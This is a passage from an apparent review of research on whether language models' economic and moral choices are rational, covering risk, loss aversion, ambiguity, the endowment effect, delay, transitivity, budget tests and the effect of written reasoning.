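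The two methods gave clearly different answers in 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly opposite preferences in 2% to 12.5%. These reversals were much rarer than those with gambles, but Ford and colleagues counted only cases in which both preferences were statistically clear, and they did not design the pairs to provoke reversals. They also did not vary the reasoning setting within a model. Qwen 3.6, which answered with thinking off, had the fewest clear disagreements, but its answers about hotels were the hardest to fit with any single set of values, so noise may have made its disagreements harder to detect.

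## Risk, loss, ambiguity, ownership and delay in models that think

Written reasoning moved language models toward expected value before thinking modes became common. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave models 9,831 choices between two gambles and asked them to predict which one a person would pick. When GPT-4o wrote a chain of thought first, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always picking the gamble with the higher expected value. The correlation was 0.28 when it answered at once, and 0.48 for people's actual choices. Chain of thought also cut the share of problems on which GPT-4o departed from this rule from 36% to 3%. This share equals its mean squared error against the rule, because GPT-4o gave one prediction per problem.

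These were predictions about other people. When the prompt instead asked what "you" would choose, GPT-4o's answers with chain of thought still had a correlation of 0.90 with the rule. The immediate answers were harder to describe. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 behavioural models to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate predictions. These models are formulas with a few adjustable parameters that describe how someone chooses. The best fit was a mixture in which GPT-4 Turbo sometimes used the stated probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them, treating a 1% chance the same as a 99% chance.

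Tak and colleagues fitted behavioural models to the choices language models made for themselves in tasks about risk, losses, unknown odds, ownership and delay. They ran each task in a neutral version and in versions meant to induce emotions such as fear. All the results below come from the neutral versions.

### Parameters of a risky choice

The response curve introduced earlier depends only on pG − S, the gap in expected value between the gamble and the sure amount. A fuller version replaces this with a gap in subjective value, ΔU:

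P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τΔU + b)), where ΔU = w(p)G^ρ − S^ρ and w(p) = e^(−β(−ln p)^α).

The utility exponent ρ sets the curvature of utility. A value of 1 means risk neutrality, and 0.5 gives the square-root chooser. The function w, named after the economist Drazen Prelec, turns a stated probability into the weight the chooser gives it. If α and β are both 1, the weight equals the stated probability, so w(p) = p. If α is below 1, the chooser gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

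Suppose α is 0.5 and the other two parameters are 1. A 50% chance then counts as 43%, so a 50% chance of $20 is worth $8.70 to the chooser, who prefers a sure $9. A 1% chance counts as 12%, so the same chooser would pay more than $11 for a 1% chance of $100.

Any positive ρ is compatible with all four axioms, but a nonlinear weighting function generally violates independence, as Buchak's r(p) = p² did in the earlier example.

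### Sharp curves and flat curves

Tak and colleagues used sure amounts from $10 to $100 and probabilities from 0.30 to 0.70, and set each gamble's expected value 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount. Without thinking, the fitted curves were often nearly flat, so the models gambled about as often when the gamble was worse than the sure amount as when it was better. With thinking, the curves rose steeply around the point where the expected values are equal. This held both when the researchers switched thinking on in the Qwen3 models and when they compared the thinking version of Olmo 3 with its instruction-tuned version. For Qwen3-4B with thinking on, the weighting function was nearly linear and ρ was close to 1.

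A coherent chooser can have a flat curve. The square-root chooser satisfies all four axioms, but she would refuse every gamble in this experiment, so her curve would be flat at zero. For example, she would take a sure $100 over a 70% chance of $164, because 0.7 × √164 ≈ 9.0 is less than √100 = 10. A model that picks at random would have a flat curve at 50%. Some of the flat curves could reflect steady caution, since *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that all twelve of its models were risk averse when they had to answer in a single token.

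Poor arithmetic could also flatten a curve, because the gaps in expected value were small. If a risk-neutral model's estimates of the gambles' values had a standard deviation of half the sure amount, it would choose the gamble 62% of the time when it was worth 15% more than the sure amount and 38% of the time when it was worth 15% less. The steep curves are easier to interpret, because a model would struggle to switch at the right point without working out pG.

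The near-linear weighting and the near-linear utility add less to this than they seem to. For a gamble with one prize and nothing otherwise, the formula gives a certainty equivalent of

S* = G × e^(−(β/ρ)(−ln p)^α).

Only the ratio of β to ρ appears in it. A chooser with α = 1 and β = ρ = 0.5 has square-root utility and treats a 50% chance as 71%. The two distortions cancel, so this chooser values a 50% chance of $20 at exactly $10. Both fitted curves therefore mostly reflect that the model switches where the expected values are equal. A gamble with two prizes could separate the parameters. If we extend the formula in the same way as Buchak's, this chooser would value an even chance of $10 or $20 at about $16.70, while a truly risk-neutral one would value it at $15.

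*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* studied a parameter similar to the steepness τ, with random choice at zero and strict maximisation at infinity. We can infer from choices only the product of this parameter and the gap in utility between the options, so its value depends on the scale of the utilities. Slopes can therefore be meaningfully compared for the same model on the same questions, but not across different experiments.

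### Gains against losses

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. To measure it, Tak and colleagues offered coin flips that won G or lost L, with each amount running from $5 to $14. The model could accept the flip or take $0. They fitted a curve of the form

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + gG − hL)),

in which g measures the pull of the gain and h the push of the loss. The loss-aversion ratio is λ = h/g. If c is zero, the model is equally likely to accept or reject when G = λL. With λ = 1, a chooser without errors accepts all 45 of the 100 flips in which the gain is larger than the loss. With λ = 2.25, a common estimate for people, she accepts only four.

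With thinking on, the Qwen3 models had a λ of about 1. Several models without thinking had unstable fits, and in some of these h had the wrong sign, so a larger loss made the model more likely to accept. This is a more basic fault than loss aversion, because a model that really preferred to risk $14 rather than $5 on a flip with the same prize would violate dominance. Tak and colleagues treat these fits as a sign that the models failed to understand the task, rather than as evidence of their preferences.

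Loss aversion need not violate any axiom, because the utility function can have a kink at zero. But as with the square-root chooser, choices can then depend on how the payoffs are described. Bini and colleagues use a pair of questions from Kahneman and Tversky. In one, people receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the other, they receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In total, both questions offer a sure $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first and the gamble in the second. This pattern violates expected utility if the outcomes are final totals.

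Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, at least among the models of 2023 and early 2024. Claude 2 gave the majority human answer to one of six such questions, while the larger, newer Claude 3 Opus did so for four. So greater capability did not by itself make these models risk neutral.

More recent models show little loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) estimated the loss-aversion coefficient λ at 0.88 to 1.59 across nine models. Five of the nine, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% when it had the lower. A Qwen model in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had a λ of 1.54 and a utility exponent for gains of 1.06 (about 0.88 in people).

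Most of the models that Marks and Vollberg tested chose a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected value, which breaks no axiom. The risk questions set by Tak and colleagues included no such ties, so they could not have revealed this pattern.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each gain or loss would feel. When the models rated amounts one at a time, the exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37, so they rated a small win almost as highly as a large one. When two of the models rated all the amounts together, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. The ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the money amounts did. A ρ near 1 therefore describes how a model chooses between gambles, and may be of little use for predicting its answers to other questions about the same money.

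### An urn with unknown odds

In the ambiguity task, the model lacked a probability it needed to calculate expected value. It could draw from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls, or from an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing a red ball from either urn paid the same prize, such as $30.

Most models, including the thinking models, chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. Qwen3-8B behaved erratically, and its choices differed substantially between thinking on and off. The instruction-tuned Olmo 3 mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the urns, which made it look neutral at first.

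The four axioms cover only lotteries with stated probabilities, so they don't settle whether this is a mistake. The usual extension is Leonard Savage's theory of subjective expected utility, in which choosers supply their own probabilities. Someone who follows Savage's theory can choose the known urn every time. She may suspect that fewer than half of the balls in the other urn are red, which would be sensible if the person paying the prize also filled that urn. Or she may think red and black are equally likely, which makes the urns equally good, and always break the tie in favor of the known one.

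Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paradox requires a second bet, on black. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) presents it with two urns of 100 balls, one split evenly between red and black and the other of unknown mix. The typical ambiguity-averse person does not care which colour she bets on, but for either colour she prefers to draw from the known urn. Let r be her probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. If she strictly prefers the known urn for red, then r < 0.5. If she also strictly prefers it for black, then 1 − r < 0.5, so r > 0.5. No value of r satisfies both, so no subjective probability fits her choices.

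Tak and colleagues asked only about red, so their results show a strong habit of choosing known odds but can't establish the Ellsberg pattern. A thinking model might still show the pattern if asked about both colours. In the three-colour version described earlier, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning and still made an inconsistent pair of bets.

A better test would include a question about each colour and add a dollar to the prize for the unknown urn, to rule out tie-breaking. It should also check for a bias toward one colour. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted a colour-bias parameter to choices in a betting task with coloured boxes, and several models had a stronger bias than people.

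Failing this test might still be defensible. Some theorists accept a rule of judging each option by its worst case across a range of possible probabilities. Suppose the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A $30 bet on either colour is then worth $9 in the worst case, compared with $15 for the known urn, so the rule favours the known urn for both colours. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* treats this rule as a plausible alternative standard of rationality, not just a description of how people behave.

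The main argument against paying much extra for the known urn is that a bettor who can choose the colour can toss a coin to pick it. She then has a 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever it contains. This argument seems good, but it doesn't apply when the prompt fixes the colour, as it did here.

A single pair of bets may also give an exaggerated picture of how people behave under uncertainty. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested all the axioms behind subjective expected utility. They found that people's choices fitted expected utility as well when the odds were unknown as when they were known, though individuals varied a lot. We would learn more about thinking models from the same kind of test than from a question about one colour.

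### Buying a mug for more than its selling price

People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, a pattern economists call the endowment effect. Tak and colleagues tested for it in language models using ordinary objects such as a plain white mug, a notebook and a travel umbrella. In one prompt, they told the model it had just received the object and asked for the minimum price it would accept. In another, they told it that it did not own the object and asked for the maximum it would pay.

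Every model tested reversed the human pattern: it would pay more to buy than it would accept to sell, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning first. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B would pay $7.89 on average but would sell for $5.17.

If the model acted on these prices, a trader could repeatedly sell it an object for $7.89 and buy it back for $5.17. The model would lose $2.72 on average each time. The human endowment effect does not expose people to this kind of loss. Someone who would pay at most $5 for a mug and sell it for no less than $8 might miss a good trade, but nobody could take her money by repeatedly selling her the mug and buying it back.

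The relevant axiom is transitivity. Suppose a model without a mug would rather buy one for $7.80 than keep its money, but once it has the mug, it would rather sell it for $5.20 than keep it. By transitivity, it should prefer having no mug and $2.60 less to having no mug and all its money. But it presumably prefers more money to less, so if the stated prices reflect its preferences, those preferences cannot be transitive.

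These prices may not show how the model would trade, because it only named them and never bought or sold anything. Tak and colleagues suspected that Qwen3-4B interpreted the selling question as a wish to get rid of the object, so they tried two other versions of the question. When the prompt said the model wanted to get rid of the object, the average selling price was $3.84. When the object was an unexpected gift and somebody else asked to buy it, the average was $4.13. Both were well below the buying price, so this explanation accounts for at most a small part of the gap. They also suggest that training models to be helpful makes them reluctant to ask for a high price.

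The words "minimum" and "maximum" could also be responsible. A model that estimates a mug's price at, say, $5 to $8 might answer $5 when asked for a minimum and $8 when asked for a maximum. Its answers would then be estimates of the market price, not of what the mug is worth to it. Researchers could check this by having the model choose between the mug and $6, in one version as an owner and in another as a buyer.

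### Waiting for money

The delay task offered a smaller payment soon or a larger one later, such as $11 today or $25 in a week. Tak and colleagues estimated how a model's chance of choosing the later payment depended on the length of the delay and on the premium, the percentage by which the later payment was larger. They used this to calculate the premium at which the model would be equally likely to choose either. For most people, this premium rises with the delay because they want more compensation for a longer wait.

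In the fitted model for Qwen3-4B with thinking on, the compensation required for waiting fell as the wait grew longer. Qwen3-8B showed the normal pattern, in which longer waits require more compensation, with thinking on or off, although thinking changed the amount required. Most of the other models, including some that think, did not show the normal pattern. Within this small group, the choice of model mattered more than whether it wrote out its reasoning.

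The four axioms treat "$25 in a week" and "$25 in a month" as two different prizes and allow any ranking of prizes, so even a strange attitude to delay can satisfy all of them. But the 4B model's pattern conflicts with dominance. Suppose the model ranks $100 today equal to both $120 in 30 days and $110 in 90 days. By transitivity, it ranks the two later payments equally. Yet anyone who receives $120 on day 30 can keep it until day 90, which is better than receiving $110 then.

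The fitted pattern may exaggerate the problem. In every question the later payment was larger, so a model that compared only the dollar amounts would always wait. If a model does this most of the time, the fitted slope depends on a few exceptions and could easily have the wrong sign. A direct choice between $120 in 30 days and $110 in 90 days would be a simpler test, because a model that picked the $110 would clearly be wrong.

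### Stated probabilities and actual decisions

In most real decisions, the probabilities aren't given. A model that recommends a treatment has to estimate how likely the illness is, and users may want to know whether the probability it reports is the one it used to make the recommendation. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using four diagnosis tasks on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The study appears to be a later version of *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR.

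For each of 200 cases per task, the researchers asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate prompt, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then ran two main tests, neither of which requires knowing the model's utilities.

The first test checks whether the stated probability includes all the information the model uses to decide. Suppose a model gives patients in two groups each a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in the first group. If the first group has the disease more often, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out. The second test checks whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

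The study varied reasoning by running GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, and it also tested DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In the table, "leftover information" measures how much the decision still reveals about the patient once the stated probability is known, and it should be zero. The "consistency margin" comes from the second test and is negative if decisions shift the wrong way.

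| Task | Leftover information, minimal | Leftover information, high | Consistency margin, minimal | Consistency margin, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.145 | 0.075 | 0.104 | 0.059 |
| Crying | 0.223 | 0.190 | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| Fever | 0.145 | 0.094 | 0.053 | 0.103 |
| Diabetes | 0.019 | 0.046 | 0.000 | 0.031 |

More reasoning reduced the leftover information in three of the four tasks, but the change was larger than the margins of error only for heart disease. The consistency margin improved in the other three tasks, also by small amounts. All four model settings failed the first test on every task, though GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 failed by small amounts. For those two, adding the decision to the stated probability made predictions of the patient's true condition about 5% to 6% more accurate on average, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

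A model can fail the first test even if its decisions are rational, because they might fit a probability it did not report. Random error can also cause a failure. If a model reports 30% in one session and 40% in another for the same patient, each report is an imprecise version of whatever guides its decisions, so the decision will add information that the report lacks. Reasoning could therefore improve the score just by making the reports steadier, much as it did with choices and prices.

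Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. If a model estimates that half of a group of patients smoke, and gives smokers a 40% chance of heart disease and the others 20%, it should give the whole group 30%. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the real data, and no model was consistently better than the others. So a model's decisions can follow its stated probabilities fairly well even when those probabilities contradict each other.

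Decisions may match stated probabilities better when the payoffs are in money. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models how likely they were to succeed at tasks and let them accept or decline contracts for those tasks. Their decisions were approximately rational given their own stated chances of success, assuming only that they preferred more profit to less. The contracts specified the payoffs, so once a model had estimated its chance of success, it faced an ordinary gamble.

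## Whether the remaining inconsistencies are random

Models that think first still contradict themselves at times, as their choices between gambles and the prices they put on them showed. When two or three single answers contradict each other, the model may have one ranking and waver when options are close, or it may have no single ranking. The chooser in an earlier example, whose estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5, had one ranking, yet 24% of her triples formed a cycle. A researcher who asks each question once can't distinguish her from someone whose preferences are cyclical. Repeating the questions helps to tell them apart, because wavering around one ranking produces a recognisable pattern of frequencies.

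### What one ranking implies about frequencies

In a random utility model, each option's utility varies from one choice to the next, and the chooser picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. In the simplest version, each option has a fixed score, and every choice adds a fresh error to each score, always from the same distribution. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the widest of the three. A should therefore beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. This condition is strong stochastic transitivity:

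if P(A over B) ≥ ½ and P(B over C) ≥ ½, then P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C).

Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that P(A over C) ≥ ½, which means that the majority choices don't form a cycle.

A more general random utility model lets the whole ranking change from one choice to the next. Any ranking that puts A over B and B over C also puts A over C, so if a mixture of rankings produces the choice frequencies for three options, then P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1, however we assign the letters. Conversely, some mixture of rankings can produce any set of frequencies for three options that meets this condition.

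| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 56% | 61% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 70% | 65% | 60% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The top row is the noisy chooser from the earlier example, who passes every test despite her cycles. The 60-60-40 row could come from someone who ranks the options A-B-C in 40% of choices, and B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A in 20% each. Each ranking is transitive, but the majority choices form a cycle. The bottom row is a coin flipper, who has no preferences and still passes every test, so these tests can detect conflicting preferences but not a lack of preferences.

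### Ten versions of Llama

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) is an early application to language models. It uses five sets of five gambles from experiments with people, which psychologists had designed to produce cycles. In one set, the first gamble gives a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble adds 1/24 to the chance of winning and takes 25 cents off the prize. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles. But she may notice that the last gamble wins much more often than the first and prefer it, which completes a cycle.

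The researchers tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Half were base models, which continue a text, and half were chat or instruct models. The researchers wrote the numbers in six ways, presented the gambles in both orders and used ten random seeds, which gave 60,000 choices. All the models had to answer in a single token, so none could reason in writing.

For each model, gamble set and format, the team calculated two Bayes factors. Each compares how well the data are predicted by a transitivity condition and by a hypothesis with no restriction. Of the 600 Bayes factors, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture condition and one against the weak condition. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

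The base models' lack of violations may not mean much. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders in which each pair was presented, so a model that always answered "Gamble 1" would appear to choose each gamble in a pair 50% of the time, and would pass. With five gambles, the test is hard to pass by luck because only about 5% of all possible sets of frequencies fit a mixture of rankings, but the set in which every frequency is 50% does fit.

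### Violations that sampling noise does not explain

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a single noisy ranking. It tested seven open models, including some that reason, on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two pedestrians a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two American cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. They compared every pair in four wordings and both orders, several times each.

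The researchers then estimated how far the frequencies would fall short of strong stochastic transitivity if each model had one ranking plus noise. They fitted the best non-decreasing curve relating the chance of choosing one item over another to the gap between the items' average win rates, and used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers. The real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. The difference remained significant at the 5% level when they analysed each wording and order separately, so position bias and changes of wording can't be the whole explanation.

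One of the models was gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and the researchers read its answers after it had finished reasoning. It would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Written reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee a single ranking. Andrews cites a similar result about beliefs, that models using extended reasoning still gave substantially inconsistent forecasts for logically related events.

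The departures were mostly small. On the car dilemmas, gpt-oss-20b's average shortfall was about 2.6 percentage points more than noise would produce. With so many comparisons, even a small departure is statistically significant.

The test also assumes that every item has the same amount of noise, but *Utility Engineering* fitted a separate variance for each outcome. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. By the paper's formula, A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C 92% of the time, and A beats C only 74% of the time. That violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though the chooser has one ranking on average and its choices involving A are just noisier. Unequal noise can't explain a majority cycle like the one with the athlete, but it might account for many of the smaller violations.

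### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model draws on several rankings. They fitted a formula in which the model sometimes chooses at random and otherwise follows one of up to five rankings. They then calculated the effective number of rankings, which equals 1 when a single ranking has all the weight. For gpt-oss-20b it was 3.9 on the car dilemmas and about 2 on each of the other tasks. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

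A mixture is therefore a useful summary, but it doesn't explain all the violations. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas, yet its excess shortfall there was 3.3 points, more than gpt-oss-20b's. Something other than a change of ranking must have caused that excess.

Several rankings also don't always mean several sets of values. City populations have a correct order, but DeepSeek-R1 14B, another reasoning model, needed about three rankings for them. Its main ranking put Denver 41st among the 50 cities, and two others put it third. The researchers describe this as structured confusion about particular items. On moral questions, a reasoning model might instead settle on one consideration early in a run, such as protecting the young, and follow it to the end. One could test this by grouping the runs by the consideration in their reasoning and checking whether the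 choices within each group are transitive.

The study allows a suggestive comparison between two related 14-billion-parameter models, although it did not switch thinking on and off. One is the conversational Qwen 2.5. DeepSeek made the other by training a Qwen 2.5 model on outputs from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The table gives each model's average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity beyond what noise would produce, in percentage points.

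| Task | Qwen 2.5 14B (conversational) | DeepSeek-R1 14B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| City populations | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Half-lives | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Car dilemmas | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The reasoning model came closer to a single ranking on three tasks, especially on half-lives, but its violations were twice as large as the other model's on the moral task. The two models differ in training as well as in written reasoning, so the table can't isolate the effect of deliberation. It also doesn't adjust for how decisive each model is, and a model that stays near 50% on every pair can have only small violations.

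### Seven moral principles

Researchers can also rule out sampling noise by reading a model's answer probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, using the probabilities that five models gave to the first token of their answers. The models had to choose the morally worse of two short scenes, each of which violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care. In one scene a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in another a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike. The researchers presented six sets of scenes in both orders and analysed each model, set and order separately, giving 60 sets of 21 probabilities, one for each pair of principles. All five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, had reasoning turned off.

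In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted one ranking of the principles. Coin flips between every pair of seven options would fit a ranking only 0.24% of the time. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2. The remaining 24 of the 60 sets contained majority cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A most of the time. Repeating the questions would not remove these cycles, because they are in the models' choice probabilities.

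Reversing the order of the scenes changed the ranking, or the location of the cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set for Grok 4.1 Fast, it moved physical care from the worst violation to the second least bad. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, and these rankings were nearly the same. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's separate sets. Pooling the two orders, the usual remedy for position bias, can therefore create a ranking that the model doesn't follow in any single condition.

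Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings. This is compatible with the finding that several orderings predict choices better than one, because Chawla and colleagues measured how well a mixture predicts, while Wasson and colleagues required it to match every probability almost exactly. A decisive model can easily fail that requirement. For example, if it always picks A over B and B over C but picks A over C only 90% of the time, the sum in the mixture condition is 1.1, which is over the limit.

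Wasson and colleagues call it an open question whether deliberation would add transitive structure. The first-token method doesn't work once a model reasons, so researchers would have to sample whole replies, which would take far more calls. If a model's true rate is 60%, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 replies and about 2.4 with 400.

### Adding a third option to the menu

Preferences over investments with stated returns look much more consistent than moral preferences. When twelve models chose between portfolios without thinking in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, eleven scored at least 0.957 on transitivity after correction for position, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. But these scores are based on single triples, while the moral test required all 35 triples in a set to be transitive. A model that got 98% of triples right, with independent errors,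 would get all 35 right only about half the time. The gap between investments and morals is therefore smaller than it appears from the scores.

The models did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same when a third option is added. In the experiment, the third portfolio had a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others, so no sensible investor would choose it. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to a change of about 17%. The only test with lower scores was the one that detects position bias by offering two identical portfolios, and eleven of the twelve models scored lower on it.

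This condition differs from the similarly named independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries rather than adding an option to the menu. Buchak's cautious chooser violates the axiom, but because she gives each gamble a fixed value, adding a bad third option never changes her choice between the other two.

The odds in favour of A can fall from 30:1 to 2:1 while A remains the more likely choice. But the simplest random utility models, in which each option has a fixed utility plus independent noise of one particular form, imply that the odds stay constant. The low scores are therefore evidence that the utilities depend on the menu. The models answered in one token, so we can't tell whether thinking would help. It plausibly could, since a model that notices that the third portfolio is worse in both respects can set it aside.

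### Dividing a budget

Economists have another test of consistency that doesn't require repeated questions. The chooser divides a budget between goods at various prices. If she picks bundle X when she could have afforded bundle Y, she reveals a preference for X over Y. The generalised axiom of revealed preference says that if a chain of such preferences leads from X to Y, then X must not have been cheaper than Y when she chose Y. By Afriat's theorem, which Andrews sets out, choices satisfy this axiom exactly when they can be explained by some utility function that increases with the quantity of goods.

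For gambles, the goods are payoffs. Suppose someone divides 100 points between accounts A and B, and a coin toss decides which account pays out. In round one, a point buys $1 in A or 50 cents in B, and she chooses $20 in A and $40 in B. In round two, the rates are swapped, and she chooses $40 in A and $20 in B. In each round, she could have bought the other round's allocation for 80 points. The two allocations are the same gamble because the accounts are equally likely to pay, so she spent 20 points more than she needed to each time.

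Afriat's efficiency index measures how bad such violations are. It shrinks every budget by the same factor until the contradictions disappear, and the score is the largest factor that works. Here it is 0.8, which suggests that she wasted up to a fifth of her budget. A score of 1 normally means no violations.

Models without a reasoning stage already do well on this test. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, found that GPT's choices about risk, time, sharing and food were more consistent than people's. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, ran the two-account task over 25 rounds, 100 times per model. On average, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.000, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.980 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.953. Averages in comparable studies of people range from 0.881 to 0.980. The two small models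 became less consistent when they had to make all 25 decisions in one reply or choose from a list of allocations.

A model can get a high score with very little thought. It could put all its points in the first account every time, or always split them equally, and score 1. In the main version of the task, the models could also see their earlier choices and repeat the same rule. Even a high score reached without such a rule would not show whether the model satisfies the independence axiom, because the utility function that fits its choices need not have the expected-utility form.

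Results are much weaker when the options have no payoffs. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) adapted the test to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 160 rounds, a model picked one set of answers from a restricted list and was told not to explain its choice. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of simulated random choosers. If all the models had chosen at random, about two would have been expected to do this. Some of the models therefore had structured preferences, but most were hard to distinguish from random choice.

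Nobody seems to have run a budget test with thinking on and off, and Andrews's review of such tests mentions none. The two-account task would leave stronger models no room to improve, but a task with more goods and more rounds would be harder. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods. Only 20 satisfied the axiom throughout, and the average index was 0.870. Aguiar and Kashaev also cite evidence that the index is highly sensitive to task design, so a fair comparison would have to give both modes the same budgets.

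## Reasoning models compared with conversational models

Researchers can also study the effect of reasoning by comparing models trained to reason at length with models tuned for dialogue. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 models and found that the models fell into two groups. Reasoning models chose almost exactly as someone calculating expected values would. Conversational models followed expected value much less closely, and their choices depended more on how the question was presented.

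### Three pairs of gambles

All the questions came from three pairs.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Each pair also had a loss version, with the same amounts and probabilities. The researchers swapped the order of the options and asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. In most questions they replaced the probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. This gave 324 questions per model. They asked each question ten times at temperature 1 and capped replies at 1,024 tokens. For comparison, 360 people in the United States chose between the same pairs.

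The researchers altered classic questions so that models could not recall the answers, but the changes were small. Pair 1, for example, is Kahneman and Tversky's choice between a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 34% chance of $2,400, with both prizes divided by 25.

### Correlation with a risk-neutral agent

For every version of a question, Ge and colleagues recorded the share of replies that picked a given option. They then correlated these shares across all versions, either between two models or between a model and a risk-neutral agent, which always picks the option with the higher expected value.

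The leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the risk-neutral agent. The leading conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) all had correlations below 0.5. People had a correlation of 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. No leading model closely resembled people, and the highest correlation with them was Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.42. The two groups of models remained distinct when the researchers reworded the start of the prompt. The average correlation was then 0.91 between two reasoning models and 0.31 between a reasoning model and a conversational one.

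A model can correlate highly with the agent and still often pick the worse gamble. If it picked the better gamble in 60% of replies to every question, the correlation would be 1, because the share of its replies choosing a given option would rise and fall exactly with the agent's.

A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean a chooser is irrational either. Suppose the square-root chooser values a loss of x at −√x. With stated odds, she takes option B in all three gain versions and option A in all three loss versions. These choices violate no axiom, but their correlation with the agent's is −0.33.

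With so few gambles, a single pair can also change the result a lot. A model that agreed with the agent on two pairs and always disagreed on the third would have a correlation of only 0.33 on the stated-odds questions. The researchers resampled the answers and found that chance variation between replies could not explain the two groups (p < 0.001). But resampling the same three pairs can't show what would happen with other gambles, and they list testing more gambles as future work in their slides.

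### Order, losses and prompts

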